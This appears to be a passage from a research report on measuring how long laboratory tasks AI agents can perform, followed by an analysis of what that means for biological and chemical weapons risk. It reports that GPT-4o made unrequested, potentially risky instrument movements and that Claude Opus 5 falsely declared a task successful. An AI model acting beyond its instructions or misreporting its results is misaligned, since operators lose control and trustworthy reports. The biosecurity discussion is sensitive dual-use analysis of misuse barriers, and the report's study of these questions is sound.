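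*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) builds long computational biology tasks by breaking published studies into chains of analyses. In each of the 20 tasks, an agent gets a study's raw data, research objective and methods, and must reproduce results such as tables of gene activity. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results well enough to preserve their biological meaning. Across all models, the success rate was 30% for results one step from the raw data, 44% for two steps and 24% for three or more, so the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. Attempts took 6.8 hours on average. But the agents worked only with existing data and prescribed methods, and did not choose experiments or operate instruments.

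### Does expert time predict success?

A horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take experts longer are also harder for agents. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* checked this on existing benchmarks, using the slope of the logistic curve. If more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, METR considered the link too weak and left the benchmark out of its main analysis. Doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by 28% at a slope of 0.25, and by 82% at a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's own software tasks.

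The nine benchmarks gave very different horizons. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used the time between failures instead of the length of tasks, and the horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

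None of METR's nine benchmarks covers laboratory work. Driving is the closest, because the software controls a machine in the physical world. Driving horizons grew slowly, and laboratory horizons may too, but one company's product is weak evidence for that.

Expert time might not predict success in laboratories at all. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, found that 44% of the tasks people find easy were hard for agents, and only 11% were easy for agents. Human time predicted how many steps the agents took better than it predicted whether they succeeded. Laboratories also have many jobs that are easy for people but hard for machines. For example, a person can free a stuck lid in ten seconds, but a robot arm may be unable to do it. A pilot study should therefore first measure how steeply agents' success rate falls as expert time increases. METR suggests that if this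 slope is too shallow, a plain percentage score may be more informative than a horizon.

### Which hours count

Suppose a task involves 90 minutes of handling samples, 30 minutes of planning and interpretation, and 20 hours of incubation. It is a 1.5-hour task if only hands-on time counts, a 2-hour task if all the work counts, and a 22-hour task if elapsed time counts. Going from 2 to 22 hours takes about 3.5 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress for software agents at one doubling every 131 days. Under the elapsed-time rule, researchers could produce the same gain by choosing tasks with longer incubations.

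The best measure of a task's length is the time a person would spend working on it, both hands-on and thinking. Hands-on time alone would leave out most of what the agent contributes, since robots do the handling. There is a precedent for excluding waiting time. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading agents by the length of the tasks they can do, counts only a person's active time.

Working time still depends on the equipment. Filling 96 wells takes a person much longer with a hand pipette than with a robot, so the experts should use the same robots as the agent. They should also know the techniques but be new to the task, as METR's testers were. Experts sometimes fail. For one computer-use benchmark, METR corrected for this by dividing human times by the human success rate. By that method, a task that takes experts four hours and that they complete in half of their attempts has a length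 of eight hours.

The incubations should stay in the tasks even if they don't count towards the length, because agents can fail at waiting. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated home where conditions kept changing while the agents worked. Some tasks required the agent to run a device for a set time or to check a room again later. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 such tasks, and two OpenAI models met them in 8. Agents often scheduled an action correctly but didn't get the device or room into the required state by the deadline.

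Researchers could test whether waiting time can be left out of a task's length by giving agents the same work with a one-hour wait and with a 20-hour wait. If agents succeed about equally often, leaving it out is justified. If they do much worse with the longer wait, a horizon based on working time needs a stated limit on waiting.

### When a run takes longer than its task

The measurement must also distinguish the length of a task from the length of an agent's run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls these the required horizon and the realized horizon, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

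*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real laboratory, where a robot arm had to bring a solution to a target acidity by adding reagents and measuring the result. The paper compared four ways of planning, and the comparison described here used the language model Qwen3.5.

| Planning method | Reached the target | Additions | Actions blocked by safety checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
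| Acting directly | No | 2 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| Reasoning between actions | Yes | 4 | 4 | 12 minutes |
| Also tracking the state of the laboratory | Yes | 7 | 15 | 39 minutes |
| The same, with lessons from earlier trials | Yes | 2 | 2 | 10 minutes |

Measuring unattended time would make the 39-minute run look the most autonomous, even though the 10-minute run did the same job with fewer mistakes. A task horizon avoids this problem because all four runs would count as attempts at one task, with a single length set by experts.

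The acidity table has only one result per method, and a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The group tested pouring more thoroughly, with 43 trials in which the arm poured set amounts of water, sugar solution or olive oil. In 41 of them, the amount poured was within 0.2 grams of the target. These are good results on real equipment, but they cover one robot doing short jobs with skills and safety rules that people designed.

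However, long runs aren't always a sign of error. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, runs with very low scores took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for runs that scored at least half marks. But among runs of the same task, time and score were almost unrelated, so most of the difference probably arose because harder tasks took longer and agents scored lower on them.

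### Passing, failing and needing help

Fitting the logistic curve requires a pass or a fail for each run, but many benchmarks award partial credit. BixBench3's best score of 48% is the share of results that passed, not the share of completed studies. A typical task asks for five results. If each had an independent 48% chance of passing, the model would complete the whole task about once in 40 attempts. The true rate is probably higher because results from the same study tend to pass or fail together.

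The pass mark also needs to be set carefully. Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 agent-made results from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the original meaning. They set the pass mark at 0.80, the average computed score of the results rated 4 or 5. But some of those acceptable results presumably scored below the average and would have failed. A better pass mark would be the one that misclassifies the fewest results, tested on a second batch that the experts had also rated.

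Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, tested agents on a real microscope that maps a surface by running a fine tip over it. Their benchmark, AFMBench, has 100 tasks, and the agents tried each one three times. GPT-4o succeeded 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 33%. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. The tasks were also short. GPT-4o needed about six steps for those it completed.

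Expert completion times would make it possible to convert such a score into a rough horizon. METR does this for benchmarks that publish only an overall score by assuming the usual slope of 0.6. If every AFMBench task took an expert ten minutes, GPT-4o's 65% would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. If each took 30 minutes, the horizon would be about an hour. The estimate would be approximate partly because the scoring gave half marks for partly correct answers, a rule explained in an earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025).

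Some agents got the right answer by doing things nobody had asked for. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to change the probe but made potentially risky movements of the tip. A pass criterion should therefore include a list of forbidden actions, and a run that includes any of them should fail even if the result is correct.

Whether a run passed should depend on an independent measurement, because the agent's own report can be wrong. In a simulated construction task in *Words to World*, Claude Opus 5 declared a recovery successful although the supporting bricks had moved about seven centimetres.

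Each run also needs rules for human help. Staff could refill reagents on a schedule, since they would do the same for an expert. The run should count as a failure if the agent needs any unplanned help. If the equipment breaks in a way that would have stopped an expert too, the testers could cancel the run and repeat it.

That last rule can be abused. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of equal length, of which ten succeed, four fail and six are cancelled. Its success rate is 50% if the cancelled runs count as failures and 71% if they are excluded. With a slope of 0.6, the second figure gives a horizon almost three times as long as the first. The testers should publish both figures, and somebody who doesn't know which model was running should decide which runs to cancel.

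### Repeated runs and their cost

Twenty tasks averaging eight hours, run six times each, take 20 × 8 × 6 = 960 instrument-hours per model, or 40 days around the clock. That assumes each task occupies the equipment for as long as an expert would work on it, and it excludes incubation time. Testing ten models one after another would take more than a year. A better model wouldn't shorten this by much, because it can't make a reaction or a centrifuge run faster.

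Koch and colleagues' 260 runs used about 1,770 hours of computer time in total. The team could rent many identical computers and run them in parallel, whereas a laboratory would have to buy and calibrate a second set of instruments to do the same.

In the set of 20 tasks proposed above, the four longest, at 24 hours each, take 576 of the 960 hours. Running each of them twice instead of six times would save 384 hours, but it would also leave less evidence on long tasks, where software measurements have been weakest.

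Repeated runs add less information than their number suggests. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, an agent either always passed or always failed the task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If the outcomes of runs on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating the average success rate at a given length. With ρ = 0.6, six runs are worth 1.5, so the whole set of 120 runs is worth 30.

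Running more tasks with fewer repeats would be a better use of the same 960 hours. They could cover 60 tasks run twice each, and those 120 runs would be equivalent to 75 independent ones. If the slope is 0.6 and the horizon is near the middle of the range, the 95% interval would extend a factor of 1.8 either way, compared with 2.6 for the 20-task plan. The larger set could also confirm that the slope is above METR's threshold of 0.25, which the smaller one probably couldn't. It would need three times as much expert time, but only once, whereas instrument time is needed again for every new model.

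Laboratory runs can also resemble one another because those done on the same afternoon share reagents, calibration and room temperature. Zhao shows that correlation within a batch can make an agent's failure rate appear to rise during a task when it doesn't, and that comparing runs from different batches avoids this. Testers should therefore spread the repeats over different days. They should also vary the order of the models, because equipment wears. On a microscope like the one in AFMBench, repeated scanning can degrade the tip, so the model tested last may have the worst instrument.

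Agents that learn from experience also complicate repeated testing. The LabEvolver arm made 40 practice attempts before its pouring tests, and the system stores lessons for later use. If it kept those lessons between repeats, the sixth run would measure an agent that had learned from the previous five. Testers could erase the memory before each run, or report first attempts and practised attempts separately.

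### Can simulators stand in for equipment?

A simulated laboratory would avoid most of the cost. Researchers could run hundreds of copies at once, skip through incubations and start every attempt from exactly the same state. Zhu and Cai note that physical systems can't always be reset this way.

The simulated biology laboratory in *Words to World* has many of the features a horizon test needs. The agent receives camera images of the laboratory and chooses one operation at a time, such as moving liquid or reading a plate. Its supplies are limited, and the simulator may introduce faults without alerting the agent. A separate program with access to the actual contents of every container scores the attempt. Average scores ranged from 59% to 85% across 12 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

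Scores differed widely between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% with one harness and 85% with another, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59% and 74%. Each combination faced only 10 to 30 cases, so some of these gaps may be noise. With 20 cases, a score of 75% could be off by 19 percentage points either way. Even so, a laboratory horizon would describe a combination of model, harness and equipment, so comparisons between models should keep the harness and equipment fixed.

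Dai and colleagues give no expert times, so their scores can't yet be converted into a task horizon. The bigger limitation is that a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of, so it would have included the foaming proteins at Genentech and the leaking seals at Argonne only if someone had already known to add them. A simulator with too little noise would also overstate the planner's performance, since in simulations by Volk and Abolhasani, adding random noise to the results made an optimiser find good conditions more slowly.

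Researchers could run all 20 tasks in simulation and repeat five of them on real equipment, which would take about 240 instrument-hours per model instead of the 960 needed to run all 20 on equipment. If the simulation overstated every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would still be correct, but the factor could grow if developers trained their agents on the simulator. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the hardware tests for each new model, and five tasks would reveal only a large change in the factor.

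### What published campaigns should report

Most laboratories will never run a standard set of tasks, but they could publish their own campaigns in a form that others can compare. A minimum report would contain:

- the goal, the criterion for success and the date on which the team fixed them
- the model, the harness and the instruments, including those available but not used
- the number of distinct conditions, repeats and rounds, and the dates on which each round's design was ready and its results arrived
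- the hours of work, waiting and idleness, and the shortest possible time for one round
- every intervention, with its time, its reason and whether it was remote
- the number of similar campaigns the team started, including those it abandoned
- an expert's estimate of the working time the campaign would have taken a person.

The last item would take an expert perhaps an hour to produce, and it would let outsiders roughly compare the lengths of very different campaigns. A reliable count of abandoned campaigns would be harder to get, because readers could check it only if the team had registered each campaign before starting.

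Volk and Abolhasani consider a platform's average lifetime across trials more important than its longest, which would make lucky runs less prominent. Repeating one experiment several times in a row can give a biased estimate of precision, so they recommend running a different, randomly chosen experiment before each repeat. This better resembles a real campaign, in which conditions keep changing.

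A list of hours and experiments still doesn't show how much a campaign learned. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing the information gained by the cost:

RoE = ΔI / C

Here C covers time, reagents, money, environmental impact and computing, and ΔI can be the drop in uncertainty of a statistical model's predictions. If experiments costing $500 reduce the average variance of those predictions from 0.40 to 0.30, the return is 0.0002 per dollar. An experiment that doesn't improve the best yield so far can still give a good return by ruling out a large region of the search space.

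The proposal's weak point is its reliance on a statistical model. An overconfident model would overstate the fall in uncertainty, so the proposal requires laboratories to show that their models' uncertainties are realistic. A language-model planner may have no statistical model, in which case someone would have to fit one to its data afterwards. Two laboratories could then calculate different returns from identical results unless they agreed on the model in advance.

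## What do these measurements say about biological and chemical weapons risk?

Growth in agent-run campaigns matters most for weapons risk if it reduces the practical skill that a harmful project needs. An agent that repairs a failed experiment by itself does part of a skilled worker's job. Running ten times as many experiments may not reduce a laboratory's need for skilled workers.

### The barrier of hands-on skill

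Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), reliance on such knowledge has been one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse of dual-use technology, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Someone can have the right information and still lack the ability to use it. Agents connected to automated laboratories might provide that ability to people who could not otherwise acquire it.

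Language models already provide some tacit knowledge as advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A novice would still have to carry out the advice by hand, but an automated laboratory could do much of that work.

Agents can also operate some of the tools used in biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on practical molecular biology, including programming a liquid-handling robot, and finds that they match or exceed the human experts in its sample. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that agents could manage initial interactions with specialised biological software. Neither result shows that an agent could get a difficult experiment to work.

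AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory, is a better example of the argument. Turner points out that human expertise still supports the system, even though the person requesting an experiment doesn't need any. But AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not living cells. They don't show whether novices could do dangerous work or how much the system would help them.

Much of hands-on skill is noticing that something has gone wrong and knowing why. When the protein samples foamed at Genentech, researchers had to tell Claude that the failure was physical, which a novice might not have known. An unaided run in which nothing went wrong would therefore be weak evidence that hands-on skill is no longer a barrier.

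### Few laboratories and controlled materials

One reply is that there are few laboratories to misuse. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only a few commercial cloud laboratories open to outside scientists. Contracts with one of them reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Customers must adapt their protocols to the provider's software, usually with help from staff who ask what the work is for.

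RAND's 2025 overview covers 15 cloud laboratory organisations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Documenting Cloud Labs*. According to the forum post, the difference arises because most of the 15 are internal platforms that an outside scientist could not use. Either way, the operators are few enough for a government to contact them all.

This reply could soon weaken. Ginkgo's new cloud service gets a handful of inquiries a day, Scientific American reports. At a demonstration in February, the company invited several conference visitors to suggest experiments in plain language, and by the afternoon the laboratory was running dozens of experiments at once. A bill before the US Congress would fund at least five more cloud laboratories within four years, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's summary, *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)* (2026).

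Small private laboratories are also getting cheaper. The forum post mentions $16,000 liquid handlers that work with open-source software, though they support few other instruments and their users still need to know biology. If the Model Hardware Standard makes equipment easier to connect, a capable laboratory might no longer need a large, identifiable operator.

A second reply is that running experiments is only part of making a weapon. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expect cloud laboratories to contribute only to development and testing, if at all. Large-scale production and weaponisation would remain major hurdles, and they consider undetected production on a military scale highly unlikely. Access to critical materials is another obstacle.

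These remaining barriers keep the absolute risk down, but they don't stop it from rising. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group of novices has a 20% chance of obtaining access and materials, then a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, then a 10% chance of completing everything after that. Its overall chance is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1%

If an automated laboratory raised the middle figure to 50%, the overall chance would be 1%, ten times as high, even with the other barriers unchanged. Better screening could cancel the increase by cutting the first figure from 20% to 2%. For a group of experts who already had an 80% chance of completing the laboratory work, perfect automation would raise the overall chance by only a quarter.

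How much automation helps a malicious user depends heavily on that user's existing skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an ongoing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or enable people with little experience.

### Does success on harmless work carry over?

The third reply is that success at optimising a known, benign process is weak evidence of ability at unfamiliar work. King notes that cloud laboratories are generally best suited to protocols built from an established set of operations. The forum post adds that much sensitive biological work is small-scale and bespoke, so automating it may take more effort than it saves. By contrast, GPT-5's protein campaign repeated a well-understood procedure thousands of times, and Ginkgo's staff handled the materials.

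However, official risk assessments face the same problem. Tests of weapons work could break national laws or treaties, and publishing the results could be dangerous, so researchers often use harmless procedures that resemble the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one such study in which models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and used models that soon became outdated.

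Neither success in a protein campaign nor failure at one harmless task can establish whether an agent could do dangerous work. The most informative harmless tests would involve an unfamiliar process and faults that nobody had described to the agent.

It can also no longer be taken for granted that users of cloud laboratories need bench experience. In May 2025, Brockmann and colleagues wrote that users still needed it to define an experiment's objectives and anticipate its failures. In the diamond study, agents later did both for a physics apparatus that people had built and described to them. Agents have not been shown to do the same for difficult biology.

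### Which measurements matter for which argument?

| Measurement | What it bears on | Relevance to misuse by novices |
|---|---|---|
| Fault recovery and protocol changes without a person | Whether agents can replace hands-on skill | High |
| Sequential depth | Whether agents can learn an unfamiliar process | Moderate, if later designs really used the results |
| Unattended time | How much skilled labour a run needs, and how often staff see it | Moderate |
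| Instrument count | How much of a project one facility could carry out | Moderate |
| Total experiments | How much data a laboratory can produce | Low |
| Ease of remote access | Who can use all of the above | Possibly the highest |

An agent's ability to recover from faults is informative about weapons risk only if it needs no expert help. QuEra's recovery script greatly reduced the number of laser faults that people had to fix, but the company's engineers had supervised its development. The result shows that an agent can save experts time. To learn whether it can replace them, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same harmless task, with and without the agent, and see whether the agent narrows the gap in performance.

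Long unattended runs reduce the need for skilled labour, but they also reduce oversight. A technician who comes in to clear a jam might notice that the work is not what the customer described. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who objects to AutoDNA on similar grounds because a user who sets up an operation and leaves "can't keep track of it".

The total number of experiments matters more for skilled users. According to the forum post, there is a real risk that cloud laboratories could generate data useful for harmful research, and larger campaigns produce more data. But a novice who can't interpret the results gains little from having more of them.

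Remote access may matter more than any of the four proxies because it determines who can use a laboratory's abilities. A malicious outsider may gain more from a less capable laboratory that accepts unreviewed orders than from a highly autonomous one that only its own staff can use. Researchers could measure access by the cost of a first experiment, the time from first contact to first result, and the share of orders that a person reviews before they run. Operators should give these figures to regulators in confidence, since a public ranking would show which laboratories have the weakest checks.

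An analyst can't use any of the proxies to predict when the skill barrier will fall, because the campaign figures don't support a fitted trend.

### How much faster could physical experiments become?

Even very capable AI would probably speed up physical experiments less than cognitive work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of both speedups in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided biomedical research into nine tasks, eight mostly cognitive and one physical, and collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. They then asked eight senior researchers whether the resulting estimates were plausible for projects they had led.

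The published speedups fell into two groups, one below threefold and the other above tenfold for physical tasks and fiftyfold for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a factor of two for both kinds of work with current AI. For a very advanced future system, they chose 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones. Their formula keeps biological waiting time separate, because cells and organisms grow no faster when a robot tends them:

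total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, three of which can't be shortened. With the advanced system, it would take

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The whole project becomes ten times faster. The cognitive work takes a hundredth of the time, but the experimental work only falls from 12 months to about 3.4, a factor of 3.6. Faster machines would help little, because the three months of waiting would remain even if everything else were instantaneous. If six of the 12 experimental months were waiting time, the project would take about 6.5 months.

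The factor of 25 is rough, and much of the evidence for it concerns ordinary automation. One of the published speedups comes from the Liverpool mobile robot, which had no language model. It ran 688 experiments in eight days. One person working by hand, at half a day per experiment, would have needed 344 days, so the robot was about 40 times faster. Most of this gain came from handling samples in parallel and working around the clock. The speedup would have been smaller compared with a well-equipped team.

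Seven of the eight researchers surveyed also thought the factor of 25 for carrying out experiments was too high, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the factor of 100 was too high. The panel was small, though, and answered when agents were considerably less capable than they are now.

The waiting time limits how fast any group could work, even a skilled one, but it doesn't stop agents from reducing the skill a project requires. A project that takes a novice a year with an agent's help is still a new risk if the novice could never have completed it before. The figures for whole projects also don't apply directly to weapons projects, because legitimate research includes delays, such as ethics approval and peer review, that a covert project would skip.

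### What triggers safeguards today

AI developers' published thresholds mostly concern what a model could help people do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", Anthropic's safety levels depend partly on a model's chemical and biological knowledge and abilities, and Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for each domain. In 2025 all three added safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic did so without definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant level.

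These short summaries mention no fixed limit on unattended hours, rounds, instruments or decisions that would trigger a safeguard, though the full frameworks may be more specific. Developers do consider evidence about laboratory automation when they judge risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have referred to tasks from *ABC-Bench*, which include programming a liquid-handling robot, in the documents that accompany their models.

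US rules depend mainly on what people order and who they are. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) discusses this policy and mentions autonomous laboratories but describes no rule specific to them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover buyers without federal funding. A Senate bill introduced in January would require gene synthesis providers in general to screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

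Export controls can also apply to cloud laboratories, including to data sent across borders. These controls depend on the item or information and its suspected use, so they apply equally to experiments designed by agents and by people. Brockmann and colleagues add that cloud laboratories generally ask customers for personal details, an affiliation and payment information, but that limited screening might not stop a determined user who concealed their identity.

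Several proposals would go further. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports that some people have called for cloud laboratories to verify their customers and form a security consortium, modelled on the one gene synthesis companies have. The forum post recommends screening the proposed protocol as well as the DNA. The planned US network of cloud laboratories would need rules on authorised access, cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to PRIA's *HR7801*, a summary of the House bill.

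*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the proposal closest to an autonomy trigger. It recommends that laboratory operators require human authorisation at safety-critical stages and keep logs that nobody can alter, and it identifies weak controls on agentic and closed-loop systems as a gap. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, likewise says the laboratory would need explicit human authorisation steps and a way to pause experiments in progress. AutoDNA's existing simulation checks the instrument code for mistakes, but Turner stresses that a harmful experiment could pass such a check without any error.

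A trigger based on hours would work badly because a 24-hour limit would catch a harmless plate left in an incubator over a weekend but miss a two-hour run in which an agent rewrote its own protocol. A better rule would require a safety review before any laboratory lets outside users run experiments that an agent can change without a person's approval. This rule would apply to laboratories of any size, and operators could check whether it covered them without calculating a growth rate.
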